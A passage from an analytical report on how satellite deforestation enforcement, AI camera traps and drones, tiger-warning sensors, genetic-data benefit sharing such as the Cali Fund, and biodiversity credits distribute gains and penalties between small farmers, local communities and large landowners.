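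Enforcement may have saved lives as well. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, used the same cloud method and estimated that DETER prevented 1,477 homicides a year, a reduction of about 15%. One explanation is that enforcement made violent competition for land less profitable. In theory, enforcement could have had the opposite effect if people who lost income from clearing turned to other crimes.

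In their homicide estimate, Araujo and colleagues also counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent to avoid missing badly recorded killings. They report similar results with other measures. Their study relies on the same assumption about clouds as the deforestation study, so the two do not independently confirm each other. If the estimate is roughly right, people in violent frontier areas benefited greatly from enforcement, including many who never received an alert.

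Assunção and colleagues found no sign that enforcement reduced farm production, and production improved the following year in municipalities with more fines. However, municipal totals can hide individual losses. For example, soy output could rise on a few large farms while a nearby family lost the use of its only pasture.

### Large and small clearings

Both DETER studies measured enforcement by the number of fines in each municipality, so they cannot show whether the fines went to large ranchers or small farmers, or how heavy they were relative to income. A $5,000 fine that could ruin a small farmer's family would count the same as one that barely affected a large ranch.

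The minimum area partly indicates who was most exposed. DETER's early alerts had a 25-hectare minimum, so they would have missed a family that cleared two hectares for crops but detected a rancher who cleared 100. Smaller farms became more visible once the minimum fell to three hectares. The limit affected where officers went but did not exempt anyone, because officers could still fine a small farmer near a large clearing.

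A minimum area also gives landowners a reason to clear in small patches. INPE advises against using Amazon patches smaller than 6.25 hectares to judge whether a farm has obeyed the rules. An owner could therefore clear ten separate five-hectare patches, 50 hectares in all, and none would count, while a neighbour's single ten-hectare clearing would. Small patches can enter the main map later if they grow past the limit, and DETER may alert inspectors to them before then.

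If owners responded this way, the estimated effect of DETER on deforestation would be too high, because PRODES would have missed some of the clearing. INPE now maps Amazon patches between 1 and 6.25 hectares in a separate series that starts in 2021. This series could help researchers look for such behaviour today, but not in the years that Assunção and colleagues studied.

### Embargoes, loans and the burden of proof

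An embargo bans the use of illegally cleared land and makes it harder to get a rural loan. With a remote embargo, officials impose the ban using satellite images and property records, without first visiting the site. This lets a small agency cover a large area and keeps its officers out of danger, but they cannot seize a tractor or ask who was driving it.

Identifying who cleared a patch of forest is harder than finding the clearing. Brazil's rural environmental registry, the CAR, often relies on boundaries that landholders declared themselves. An image can show that someone cleared land inside a registered farm, but not whether the owner, a tenant or an invader did it. A land grabber who clears unregistered public forest may be harder to punish remotely than a small farmer who registered as the law required.

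PRODES cannot establish that a clearing was illegal. Almeida and colleagues stress that PRODES also maps authorised clearings, and that a patch stays on the map even if the forest grows back. INPE removes a patch only if the map does not match the satellite image.

A landowner who thinks INPE made a mistake must request a review online. The request must include the farm's registry number and a 36-character code for each patch, which the owner has to find in a downloadable map file. Field photographs or an expert report are optional but help. INPE promises an answer within 60 days. The owner of a large ranch can pay a consultant to do this, but a small farmer may have neither mapping software nor a reliable connection, and could miss a planting season while waiting.

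Banks are due to use the same maps. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Bronoski, 2026) describes a rule requiring them to check PRODES for illegal clearing after July 2019 before approving rural credit. If a cleared patch appears, the owner can borrow for that land only by showing a permit, a recovery or legalisation plan, or an expert report that no clearing took place after that date.

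Under the rule, a property in the Amazon can have up to 6.25 hectares of mapped clearing in total and still qualify, as long as it is not under an embargo. This allowance is proportionally much larger for small farms, since it covers nearly a third of a 20-hectare farm but about 0.1 per cent of a 5,000-hectare ranch.

Brazil's monetary council has twice postponed the rule, which was due to start in January 2026 and will now not apply fully until January 2028. The news organisation Repórter Brasil found farms in the state of Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit in the meantime, which banks might have refused if the rule had been in force. After the first postponement, the checks were due to start with larger properties in April 2026, so large landowners were among those who benefited from the second.

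Congress may weaken the penalties further. On 2 September 2026, the Senate passed a bill on embargoed land and sent it to the lower house, according to Senado Federal's *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026). The bill would require environmental agencies, when notifying landowners of an offence, to tell them that a settlement is an option. *Aprovadas regras que facilitam regularização de áreas rurais embargadas* (2026) explains that economic penalties such as the credit block would end if an agency failed to respond to a settlement request within 60 days.

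This could help a small farmer whose case has sat in an office for months. It could also help large offenders, because an understaffed agency would release them by falling behind. Gonçalves (2026), in *Urgência de PL que flexibiliza sanções ambientais acende alerta*, reports that the Climate Observatory, a Brazilian network of environmental groups, has warned that a bill to relax environmental sanctions would weaken enforcement and increase the risk of deforestation.

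### Coffee, cocoa and the EU regulation

The EU Deforestation Regulation extends satellite checks to farms that may never deal with Ibama or a bank. It bars seven commodities, including coffee and cocoa, from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. EU companies are legally required to check, but they need evidence from the farms.

After repeated delays, the EU deforestation regulation will apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026. Most micro and small companies have until 30 June 2027, according to Mercer (2026), in *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*. The later date may not help a small grower abroad, because a large European buyer can already ask for records. In September, Condon (2026) reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* that a briefing for Australian exporters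 seemed to remove any doubt about the start date.

The EU rules are stricter about small clearings than Brazil's credit rule. INPE has made a separate map of land cleared by the end of 2020, in patches as small as half a hectare. A family that cleared two hectares of Amazon forest in 2022 could still qualify for a Brazilian rural loan but could not sell coffee from that land to the EU.

Mistakes in such a map can hurt farmers who have cleared no forest. Coffee and cocoa often grow under taller trees, which can look like forest from above. If the map wrongly shows an old shaded plot as forest in 2020, replacing its ageing trees in 2023 could look like deforestation. Analysts cannot assume that nearly all tree loss in a coffee-growing district is loss of native forest. Slough and colleagues could assume this in the Peruvian communities they studied because the area had almost no large tree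 plantations.

A map can have high national accuracy and still misclassify many plots of a particular crop. A hypothetical map that is 98% accurate on the 99% of land that is easy to classify, and 60% accurate on the 1% under shaded coffee, would have an overall accuracy of 97.6% but be wrong about roughly two in five coffee plots. A farmer or buyer needs the error rate for small plots of the relevant crop.

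Even a low error rate can affect many innocent farmers when few have cleared forest. In another invented example, 20 of a cooperative's 1,000 farms have cleared forest since 2020. The map flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 farms. If a buyer dropped all 67 flagged farms, 73% of those dropped would be farms that had not cleared forest since 2020.

Small farms are also more vulnerable to errors in position. INPE allows a margin of 60 metres where a PRODES clearing overlaps a farm's boundary, because neither map is exact. On a square one-hectare farm, every point is within 50 metres of the edge, so an error within that margin could place a neighbour's clearing anywhere on the farm. On a square 100-hectare farm, only about 23% of the land is within 60 metres of the edge. INPE says officials and banks should disregard overlaps that stay inside the margin, and importers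 would need a similar rule to treat small farms fairly.

The farmer may also have less chance to correct the European map. Almeida and colleagues list it among the data that INPE will not reconsider through its online review service. An importer could accept other evidence, such as old photographs or a field visit. But if collecting it cost $100 per farm, that would add $100 a tonne for a farmer who sold one tonne of coffee and $1 a tonne for an estate that sold 100. The buyer would have a financial reason to choose the estate, even if both had obeyed the law.

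Lower costs could reduce this pressure. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*, a post from the certification firm SCS Global Services, puts the fall in compliance costs at 75%, but an average saving for companies may not reach the farms that have to produce the evidence. In *Smallholders and the European Union Deforestation Regulation*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development looks for ways to keep small farmers in these supply chains.

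The regulation has not yet started, so its effect on farmers' incomes is still a forecast. Large companies could also face penalties. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) is about major palm oil companies at risk of breaking the rules. If authorities fine those companies and buyers help small suppliers prove their case, the burden could fall mainly on firms that can afford it.

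### What directs the gains and the penalties

The most important design choice is whether to tie a penalty to the person who cleared the forest or to the cleared land. Seizing a logger's tractor punishes someone at the scene, while an embargo, a refused loan or a rejected coffee shipment affects whoever owns or farms the land. In the Peruvian communities, where outsiders did most of the clearing, land-based penalties could have punished residents for an invasion they had tried to stop.

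Communities are more likely to gain when they receive the alert early and decide what to do about it. The Peruvian programme also paid monitors for patrolling whether or not they found anything, so they earned an income without having a reason to accuse a neighbour. The monitoring scheme led by Kanindé in Rondônia likewise pays residents. Communities also need officials who will respond when they call, because three monitors cannot arrest an armed gang. Without that help, communities that receive alerts may end up doing dangerous work that the state has failed to do.

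Small farmers are more likely to be punished when a satellite map alone can trigger a penalty and the farmer has to prove the map wrong. A higher minimum cleared area for penalties spares many small farms, but it also lets large owners avoid them by clearing in small patches. One compromise would be to add up all the clearing on a property and set an allowance that covers a family's crops but not a rancher's clearing.

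Human review could prevent some mistakes. On 4 November 2026, a Senate committee in Brazil approved a bill on AI, sensors and drones in environmental protection that would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects, according to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The bill still has to pass the environment committee. Supervision would be more useful to a small farmer if the official visited the farm and could see that the supposed forest is a coffee plot. An official in Brasília looking at the same image would probably repeat the mistake.

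## Cameras, microphones and drones that record people

A camera on a forest path can record a person's face, what they were carrying, and the time and place, whereas a satellite image can show that someone has cleared a forest but not who. Conservation groups install most such cameras to study animals, but the cameras also photograph people who gather firewood, herd cattle or hunt. Some parks in India now use AI cameras to catch intruders, and similar cameras can warn that a tiger is near a village.

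### From a passer-by to a searchable record

Camera traps photograph people as well as animals. Before automatic sorting, a picture of a villager might go unnoticed among thousands of pictures of empty grass. If a project takes 100,000 pictures and 1% show people, a biologist who spends ten seconds on each picture would need about 278 hours to find all the people. A detector such as MegaDetector, which labels animals, people and vehicles, can put those 1,000 pictures in one folder, where anyone with access can sort them by date and camera.

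Newer cameras send pictures immediately. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) describes TrailGuard AI, a camera with a chip that checks each picture and sends those likely to show animals or people to officials over the mobile network. In mid-2022 the researchers placed 12 of these cameras in a forest corridor in central India. Pictures of tigers reached officials' phones or email in 30 to 42 seconds. Three cameras within 300 metres of a village also sent daily pictures of residents grazing cattle or collecting forest products.

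AI cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve, in eastern India, send officials photographs of people, cars and motorcycles within two minutes, with GPS coordinates, so that officials can send a patrol to intercept them. The reserve has about 900 of these cameras and is adding 500 more at about 45,000 rupees (roughly $500) each, according to OrissaPOST's *500 more AI cams in STR for wildlife protection* (2026). The field director credits the network with several arrests. The article does not report how many people patrols stopped by mistake or whether any arrests led to a conviction.

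Adams's *Conservation by algorithm* discusses the automation of conservation decisions. One example is a system in which a computer identifies a threat and enforcement staff respond. But recognising a person is much easier than recognising a poacher. If 1,000 people walked past a reserve's cameras in a month and five were poachers, a perfect person detector would send 199 alerts about other people for every alert about a poacher. Chhattisgarh, in central India, is testing a system that sends officials WhatsApp alerts about animals and "suspicious human activity" (Hindustan Times, *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras*, 2026). What counts as "suspicious" will determine whether officials send a patrol to someone collecting firewood.

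After a camera sends an alert, copies of the picture may remain on its memory card, on a server and on every phone that received it. Staff can forward them, or hand them to the police years later.

### What camera-trap researchers reported

Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), in *Human Bycatch*, investigated how often wildlife cameras photograph people. They searched for published camera-trap studies and emailed a questionnaire to 973 researchers in March 2017. The 235 who replied, about a quarter, described their most recent projects, which covered 65 countries.

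| What researchers reported about their latest project | Share |
|---|---|
| The cameras photographed at least one person | 90.1% |
| The project set out to photograph people | 8.1% |
| Pictures showed someone doing something the researcher judged illegal | 50.7% |
| The project made use of pictures of illegal activity | 44.3% |
| The project had a procedure in advance for pictures of people | 26.6% |
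| Someone outside the project interfered with a camera | 76.1% |

Far more projects used pictures of people than had planned to take them. A research camera can therefore become an enforcement tool without anyone deciding that it should. The published papers rarely discussed this. Sandbrook and colleagues searched 1,265 of them and found that 83 mentioned camera theft but only two mentioned privacy.

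About two-thirds of respondents thought people interfered with cameras because they feared what would happen to the pictures, while 54% suspected that people wanted to sell or reuse the equipment. Respondents were guessing at other people's motives. Damage was more common in projects where people appeared in over 1% of pictures, which fits the first explanation, but it could also fit the second, since more potential thieves pass cameras on busy paths.

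Most researchers (59%) told local people about the cameras, but only about one in eight of these researchers asked for permission. Informing people was not associated with less interference or fewer objections. It may still help, since some researchers may have informed people only after trouble started.

The survey left out park staff who use cameras but do not publish research, and they are probably more likely to photograph people on purpose. It also predates most of the AI cameras now in use, so the share of projects that act on pictures of people may have changed considerably.

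Of the 45 South American projects, 37 photographed people. In eight of the 45 (18%), people appeared in at least a tenth of the pictures, compared with 29% of projects in Asia. One respondent said that hunters in Brazil worry about the pictures because hunting is illegal there. The questionnaire went to researchers, so it shows how often cameras recorded people in South America but very little about what happened to those people afterwards.

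### Women in the forest around Corbett

Between October 2018 and December 2019, Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, interviewed about 270 people living around the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India. In *The Gendered Forest*, Simlai and Sandbrook (2024) argue that cameras and drones extended men's control over women into the forest, where women had been relatively free of it. Women collect firewood and herbs there, and many stay for long hours to escape violence or heavy drinking at home.

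According to the University of Cambridge, rangers flew drones over women to frighten them out of a forest where they had a legal right to collect. Women also said they talked and sang more quietly near camera traps because they did not know who was watching or listening. They sing partly to keep elephants and tigers away, so being quiet could endanger them. A tiger later killed one of the women whom the researcher Simlai had interviewed, but one death is not enough to establish whether the cameras contributed.

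*Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) reports that a wildlife camera photographed an autistic woman relieving herself, that men shared the picture in local Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and that villagers destroyed nearby cameras in response. Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze* points out that wildlife researchers often assume people destroy cameras for a different reason, to hide a crime.

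The forest department accused Simlai of breaking the conditions of his research permit. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), he replies that the permit covered a separate study of the department's staff, and that he did not need permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve. He also thinks the press sensationalised his findings, with headlines implying that the state had ordered officials to spy on women.

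Interviews like these can show how surveillance harms people, but not how many women it affects or whether other reserves are similar. The worst abuses did not require AI, since people flew the drones and forwarded the photograph. The main problem was access to the images. Simlai says that even the lowest-ranking forest staff in India can open camera-trap pictures, and that many of these staff are friendly with men in the villages. Software that sorted all the pictures of people into one folder would make such abuse easier.

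Jaime Paneque-Gálvez, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, told Science Media Centre Spain that these technologies often harm Indigenous and local communities in and around protected areas. He was commenting on the Indian study, not reporting interviews from Latin America. Conditions in the Amazon may differ. Some Indigenous communities there run their own monitoring, and poor mobile coverage makes instant alerts harder to send, but residents may also live further from any office where they could complain.

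### Whom the cameras record most

People who depend on the forest pass its cameras most often. A woman who walks past a camera twice a day, five days a week, to fetch firewood does so 520 times a year, while a tourist who visits once might pass it twice.

They may also find it harder to prove that they did nothing wrong. In Sandbrook and colleagues' survey, 48% of projects photographed people carrying weapons or traps, and 43% photographed people whom the researchers considered trespassers. A picture of a man with a gun does not show whether he has a right to hunt for food. A landowner can produce a title or a permit, which a family whose claim the state has never recognised does not have.

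Complaining can be risky too. Simlai says the forest department treats some Scheduled Tribe and Scheduled Caste villages as illegal encroachments. These are India's official categories for historically disadvantaged groups. If a woman from one of these villages complained about a photograph, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest.

Sandbrook and colleagues found no link between a country's income level and how often people objected to cameras or interfered with them. But national income is a crude measure of who bears the burden, because a wealthy rancher and a landless herder may live in the same country.

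### Voices, and peoples living in isolation

Sound recorders can pick up people talking and singing as well as birds. A recorder that runs for one minute in every ten collects 72 hours of sound in a month. Nobody is likely to listen to all of it, but a program that detects speech could find the minutes with voices, and another could transcribe them if it supported the language.

A recorded conversation may reveal a hunting plan, a family dispute or the location of a sacred site. Beery warns that others could use such recordings to monitor communities without their consent or to criminalise traditional uses of land. The risk lasts longer if an institute publishes its raw recordings, because people can search them later with better software.

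An institute could delete every clip that contains speech before sharing the rest, though it would lose any bird calls in those clips. A device that reported only species names would not need to store voices, but nobody could check its results later.

Some Indigenous groups in the Amazon avoid contact with outsiders. Asking for their consent would require contact, which could expose them to diseases they have little immunity to. A wildlife camera or recorder could reveal where they live, how many they are or what language they speak. Officials might use this information to keep loggers out, but loggers or missionaries might use it to find the groups. Blurring faces would not help much, because the danger comes from revealing their location. The safest policy is to keep wildlife sensors out of areas where these groups may live, and to keep any accidental recordings and their coordinates out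 of shared databases.

### Warnings of tigers and elephants

The people who pass the cameras most often may also benefit most from a warning. Nepal had 245 tiger attacks on people between 2010 and 2024, and 141 of the victims died, according to Mongabay's *AI tiger-warning system rooted in local knowledge stalls for lack of support* (2026). Many men have left rural Nepal to work abroad, so more women now go to the forest edge for firewood and fodder. Mongabay's *Rural women at increasing risk of human wildlife conflict in Nepal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a tiger killed Binita Pariyar, a 17-year-old from a marginalised Dalit family, while she was cutting grass for her livestock.

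Several projects have tried to give earlier warnings:

| System | Reported results | Evidence of fewer attacks or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| TrailGuard cameras, central India | 61 tiger detections in two months, from 8 of 12 cameras | Too few cameras to tell |
| Alarm-call sensors, Nepal | A four-month pilot with sensors at about $50 each | The project ended before anyone could find out |
| WWF and partners, Nepal | Over a million wildlife alerts | None given with the count of alerts |
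| Railway cameras, southern India | Over 7,100 elephant alerts, and trains slowed or stopped over 3,280 times | No elephant deaths in two and a half years, but no comparison |

The Nepalese pilot built on local people's practice of listening for the calls that deer and monkeys make when they notice a tiger. Researchers trained a model to recognise the calls of three species and ran it on solar-powered sensors in the Dalla Community Forest, near Bardiya National Park, from December 2024 to March 2025. *An autonomous network of acoustic detectors to map tiger risk* explains that Nepal needs ways to manage the danger from tigers without reducing people's or animals' use of the forest.

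The test was too short to show a fall in attacks, even if the system worked perfectly. The country averages about 16 attacks a year, so a single community forest would probably have very few in four months. A useful trial would need many villages and several years. In the meantime, researchers could measure how many alerts were false, how many people received alerts in time, and whether those people changed their route.

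The railway system, which has been running for longer, uses thermal cameras, AI and human monitors to warn train drivers near Coimbatore about elephants, according to IANS's *AI surveillance helps prevent elephant deaths on Coimbatore railway stretch* (2026). The absence of deaths is stronger evidence that the system works if deaths were common before. If trains had killed an average of one elephant every two years, there would be about a 29% chance of no deaths in two and a half years even without the system. At an average of three deaths a year, the chance would be under 0.1%. Because the system protects elephants from trains, its results do not show that similar cameras would protect villagers.

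According to WWF's *Wild tiger population growth highlights the critical work of coexistence in Nepal*, early warnings and predator-proof livestock enclosures have together protected the livelihoods of more than 5,000 households. The two should be evaluated separately, because a strong enclosure can protect goats even if nobody reads an alert.

A warning also has to reach the person in danger. Beery writes that AI cameras in India alert nearby villagers to tigers. In the TrailGuard test, officials received the pictures within a minute, but they were slow to tell village leaders and passed on only the detections that worried the officials themselves. Rajasthan's new system also alerts forest officers when a tiger leaves the forest, according to The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026). A woman without a phone who is out cutting grass would depend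 on an officer calling someone who could find her. A siren might reach her sooner.

Residents can also prompt the monitoring. In September 2025, people living near Parsa National Park in Nepal reported a tiger close to their homes, and officials asked the conservation charity ZSL to install real-time cameras nearby. WildCats Conservation Alliance's *A tigress, two cubs and eight days to prevent conflict in Nepal* (2026) describes a deployment of only three cameras. This approach exposes fewer people to surveillance than a permanent network.

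### Drones in the hands of residents

Drones can make community patrols safer. The monitoring kits in the Brazilian state of Acre include a drone, so a patrol can check from a distance whether a mining camp is occupied and, if it is, take a photograph for the police and leave. The practical case for this is good, but testing it would require comparing how often patrols with and without drones met armed intruders. However, Mongabay India's *Privacy concerns rise as wildlife surveillance tech watches people* (2023) reports that people have shot at researchers' drones. Miners who heard a drone might also guess which village had sent it.

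Simlai has also studied the Van Gujjars, Indian herders whom the authorities have repeatedly evicted from forests. Although rangers at Corbett used drones to drive people out of a forest, the Van Gujjars now use them, along with GPS and satellite images, to map the land they are claiming under India's Forest Rights Act so that they can return.

### What the safeguards can prevent

If the Corbett camera had automatically blurred or deleted pictures of people, nobody could have shared the picture of the woman. In *Camera traps designed for animals are now invading human privacy*, published in The Conversation, Sandbrook's team suggests that software could blur such pictures before any human sees them. Blurring them inside the camera would also protect people when someone steals a memory card, which happened to about 8% of the projects in the survey.

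However, blurring can leave people identifiable. If a detector missed 5% of people, 50 out of 1,000 pictures of them would remain clear. In a small village, clothing and the time of day might identify someone even with a blurred face. TrailGuard filters pictures before sending them, but it keeps those it treats as false triggers on its memory card, so a picture of a person it failed to recognise could still be there. Villagers cannot tell from the outside what a camera stores, though an engineer can test it by walking past and inspecting the card. Deleting pictures would also destroy evidence that communities could use against miners who invade their land.

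Reserves can agree on camera locations with residents to keep cameras away from bathing places and firewood paths. Munish Kumar, an activist near Corbett, complained in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women* that nobody tells women about cameras where they collect wood. Residents could check the agreed locations with a map, but they might miss extra cameras that staff had hidden. TrailGuard's camera, for example, is about the size of a large marker pen, and its developers consider concealment important. Publishing exact locations would also help poachers and thieves, so a reserve could agree on camera-free zones instead. These zones would not protect people from long-range cameras. Rajasthan's new cameras have a range of eight kilometres in every direction, so one with a clear view could cover about 200 square kilometres.

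A retention limit restricts how long a project keeps its pictures. If a camera took 20 pictures of people a day, a 30-day limit would keep no more than 600 on the server, while without a limit there would be 7,300 after a year. That would leave fewer pictures for the police to request or a hacker to steal, but it would not stop someone from sharing a picture on the first day. An independent auditor could check that old pictures had been deleted from the server and its backups, but probably not from every guard's phone, so WhatsApp is a poor way to send pictures of people.

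A ban on using the pictures in prosecutions could protect people who gather firewood or hunt for food. About 8% of the researchers in the survey already did something similar informally. They used pictures of illegal activity in ways meant to spare the people in them or avoid a backlash against the project, such as by reporting them only after the project had ended. A total ban would also protect commercial poachers, so a reserve might allow evidence of specified serious crimes and exclude everything else. However, a research project's promise may not bind the police, and the abuses at Corbett did not involve a court. A defence lawyer can check whether a photograph is in the case file, but may never learn that a patrol used one to decide where to wait.

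## Income from genetic data and biodiversity credits

Biodiversity data can also earn money for the people whose land it comes from. A company might pay for an enzyme that a model helped it find in genetic data from a tropical forest, or for video evidence that jaguars still live on a farm. Indigenous Peoples and local communities are supposed to receive a large part of both kinds of payment, but the documented sums are still small.

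### Searching genetic data for useful molecules

In conventional bioprospecting, biologists collect an organism, grow it or isolate a compound of interest, and test it in a laboratory. This is slow and expensive, partly because the results depend on the purity of the samples. Cañas and colleagues propose a computer-based search of native Colombian species that would first reduce the number of candidates, for example by using existing data to predict which families of metabolites (the small molecules an organism makes) have a useful function.

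The Humboldt team proposes to do this with LangChain, an open-source toolkit for connecting language models to other data and programs. The team does not report finding any compounds or earning any income.

Other models work directly on genetic sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Developers can hide some of the letters in millions of these strings and train a model to fill them in. The model learns which combinations tend to occur together, and researchers can use it to look for proteins likely to do a particular job, such as an enzyme that still works in hot water. Sequences from unusual habitats are valuable because they contain variants that a model could not learn from European farm soil. Species-rich countries therefore have genetic material that developers want, but a company with more computers than the Humboldt Institute can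 search the same open databases faster.

### Why rules for physical samples miss databases

The main international rules on genetic resources date from a time when researchers had to collect physical samples. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement within the Convention on Biological Diversity, a country can require foreigners to get permission and sign a contract before collecting plants or soil. The contract can promise the country a share of any profit.

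Scientists usually upload sequences to open databases when they publish their results. Suppose a team collects a soil microbe in Putumayo under a valid permit and contract, then publishes its genome. Ten years later, a company in Boston downloads the file, orders a synthetic copy of one gene, and sells the enzyme it produces. The company never handled the sample or signed the contract. Some countries, including Brazil, have extended their own laws to genetic information, but their officials can't see who downloads a file from a foreign server.

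AI makes it harder to trace a product to its source. A person who copies one gene knows which organism it came from, but a protein designed by a model trained on millions of sequences may resemble thousands of them without matching any. Cañas and colleagues hope AI can help trace products made from biodiversity so that local and Indigenous communities receive more of the benefits. That seems more feasible for plant extracts than for AI-designed proteins.

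### The Cali Fund

Governments created the Cali Fund to collect money for the use of digital sequence information, the treaty term for genetic data in databases, without tracing each sequence. They adopted it at the convention's 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, and it began operating in February 2025. Governments invite pharmaceutical, cosmetics and biotechnology companies, along with plant and animal breeders, to pay 1% of annual profit or 0.1% of revenue. A preparatory document suggested that these industries could provide $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026), relaying Agence France-Presse.

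A hypothetical company with $500 million in revenue and $50 million in profit would owe $500,000 at either rate, 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. The two amounts are equal whenever profit is 10% of revenue. If the company could choose the lower amount and its profit were $100 million, it would pay on revenue and still owe $500,000. If its profit were $20 million, it would pay on profit and owe $200,000.

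The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision from the president of the 2026 conference, contains an interim formula for sharing out the money. Applied to a payment of $500,000, it gives these amounts:

| Recipients | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous Peoples and local communities in developing countries and economies in transition | 90% of the communities' half, divided among countries by the same formula as the other half | $225,000 |
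| Indigenous Peoples and local communities in developed countries | 10% of the communities' half | $25,000 |
| Developing countries and economies in transition | Equal shares | $50,000 |
| The same countries | Larger shares for poorer countries | $25,000 |
| The same countries | An index of each country's importance for biodiversity | $175,000 |

The formula favours species-rich countries such as Colombia and Brazil, whether or not the company used a sequence from either. This avoids disputes over the origin of each gene, but it also means that people living where the Putumayo microbe came from would receive no more than a community whose forest contributed nothing to the product.

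The draft allows the communities' half to be paid through national authorities, directly through institutions that communities choose, or both, in line with national law. A government that distrusts its Indigenous organisations could therefore try to keep control of the money.

### Receipts, and the decisions in Yerevan

By October 2026, the British companies TierraViva AI and Prozomix and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid a total of $7,085, and two other companies had pledged $3,571. The communities' half of the receipts would be about $3,540, just enough to buy one of the cheapest monitoring kits for a single community in Acre.

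Payment is voluntary, and Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told Agence France-Presse that a company that pays puts itself at a disadvantage against competitors that do not. She also said that early receipts alone could not show whether the fund would succeed. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country has a law encouraging contributions or is considering one.

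Companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under national law, so they want governments to accept the fund's certificates as proof of payment. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations said the fund also overlaps with existing law and is based on wrong assumptions about how drug researchers use genetic data. Companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but their worry about double payment is reasonable, and governments could remove it.

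The convention's next conference, COP17, ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. Countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft on genetic data kept the two rates and voluntary payment. It proposed temporary annual certificates for companies that contribute, and a working group to develop the system before the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It also proposed seeking views on basing payments on particular products and services instead of a whole company's profit or revenue. The adopted wording may differ in detail.

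The draft leaves open what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data and invites governments, communities and companies to comment. A drug company that downloads sequences is clearly a user, but a company that rents an AI model someone else trained on those sequences might not be. If governments left such companies out, the fund could lose contributors as more of them switched from searching databases to renting models.

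The draft would let the fund pay out before 2028 only if it collected $150 million, about 21,000 times its receipts so far. That would take 300 payments from companies like the one in the example. Donors and investors announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding at the conference, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). For now, conventional funding therefore matters far more to poor countries than income from genetic data does.

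Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) gives the view of the CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups. The alliance worries that the system could become another way to take genetic resources from the Global South without consent or a fair return. It wants provider countries and communities to help decide how others generate and use the data. More contributions would not meet this demand, because a community could receive payment for data it never wanted anyone to collect.

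### Royalty agreements

A company can sign a contract before it collects samples, promising the people or government in charge of the site a royalty on later sales. Basecamp Research, a London company that trains AI models on genetic data, has such agreements with partners in the countries where it takes samples.

A royalty goes only to the site that a product came from, whereas the Cali Fund would spread the money more widely. In a hypothetical case, an enzyme from one reserve brings in $20 million a year, and a 1% royalty gives the reserve $200,000 of that. If only one site in 500 led to such a product, the average would be $400 per site a year, but the other 499 sites would get nothing.

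The parties could also divide the royalty by how much data each site supplied, which would suit a product that a model designed from many sequences. A reserve that provided 0.1% of the training data would receive $200 a year from the same enzyme. The partners would have to trust the company's records, since they could not tell from the finished model how much it had learned from their samples.

The main advantage of a royalty over the Cali Fund is that a partner can sue a company that breaks the contract. The partner can also ask for upfront benefits such as equipment or training, which are useful because most samples never earn royalties. But a park authority with no lawyer may accept poor terms, and if the ministry signs, nearby villages may receive none of the money. The contract also binds only the company that signed it. Rivals can train on open databases for free, so paying royalties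 puts a company at the same competitive disadvantage as contributing to the Cali Fund.

### How sensors support a biodiversity credit

A biodiversity credit is a tradable certificate for a measured conservation result. Buyers pay for the result, and the money is supposed to fund the work behind it. Carbon credits all represent a tonne of carbon dioxide, but biodiversity has no common unit. Zynobia Newman, Steele and Ducros (2023), in *Biocredit catalogue*, describe 11 developers whose credits measure very different things:

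| Developer | What one credit represents |
|---|---|
| Savimbo | A chosen species present on one hectare for 60 days |
| RePLANET | A 1% improvement, or avoided loss, in the median of several measures on one hectare |
| South Pole, in Australia | 1.5 square metres of protected land |

Different sensors suit different credits. A satellite image can confirm that protected land still has trees but reveals little about the animals under them. A camera trap can prove that a particular species was there. A model such as BirdNET can count the bird species in sound recordings, for use in a broader measure like RePLANET's.

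RePLANET records several measures at a site, repeats them after three to five years, and takes the median percentage change. If five measures changed by −3%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median would be 5%, and each hectare would earn five credits. The company aims for a price of $5 to $10 per credit and returns 60% of it to Indigenous Peoples and local communities.

Changing the software between surveys could distort such a comparison. Suppose a forest has 60 bird species and the first survey's software detects half of them, or 30. Four years later, an updated version detects 60%, or 36. The count has risen by 20% although the forest still has the same 60 species. If that were the median change, each hectare would earn 20 credits, worth $100 to $200, because of the software update. The developer could avoid this by running the new version on the old recordings, if they had been kept.

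### Savimbo's jaguar credits

Savimbo is a US company, founded in 2022, that sells biodiversity credits from the Colombian Amazon. Local people place camera traps on land they own or manage. Mongabay's *An Indigenous-led biodiversity credit scheme in the Colombian Amazon* (2024) explains that communities there chose the jaguar as their indicator species, so a jaguar video generates a credit once Savimbo has validated it. Each credit covers the 30 days before and the 30 days after the sighting. Savimbo identifies the animals through a process that its founder, Drea Burbank, calls automated. Burbank does not specify how much of this work AI does, and people can recognise jaguars with little assistance.

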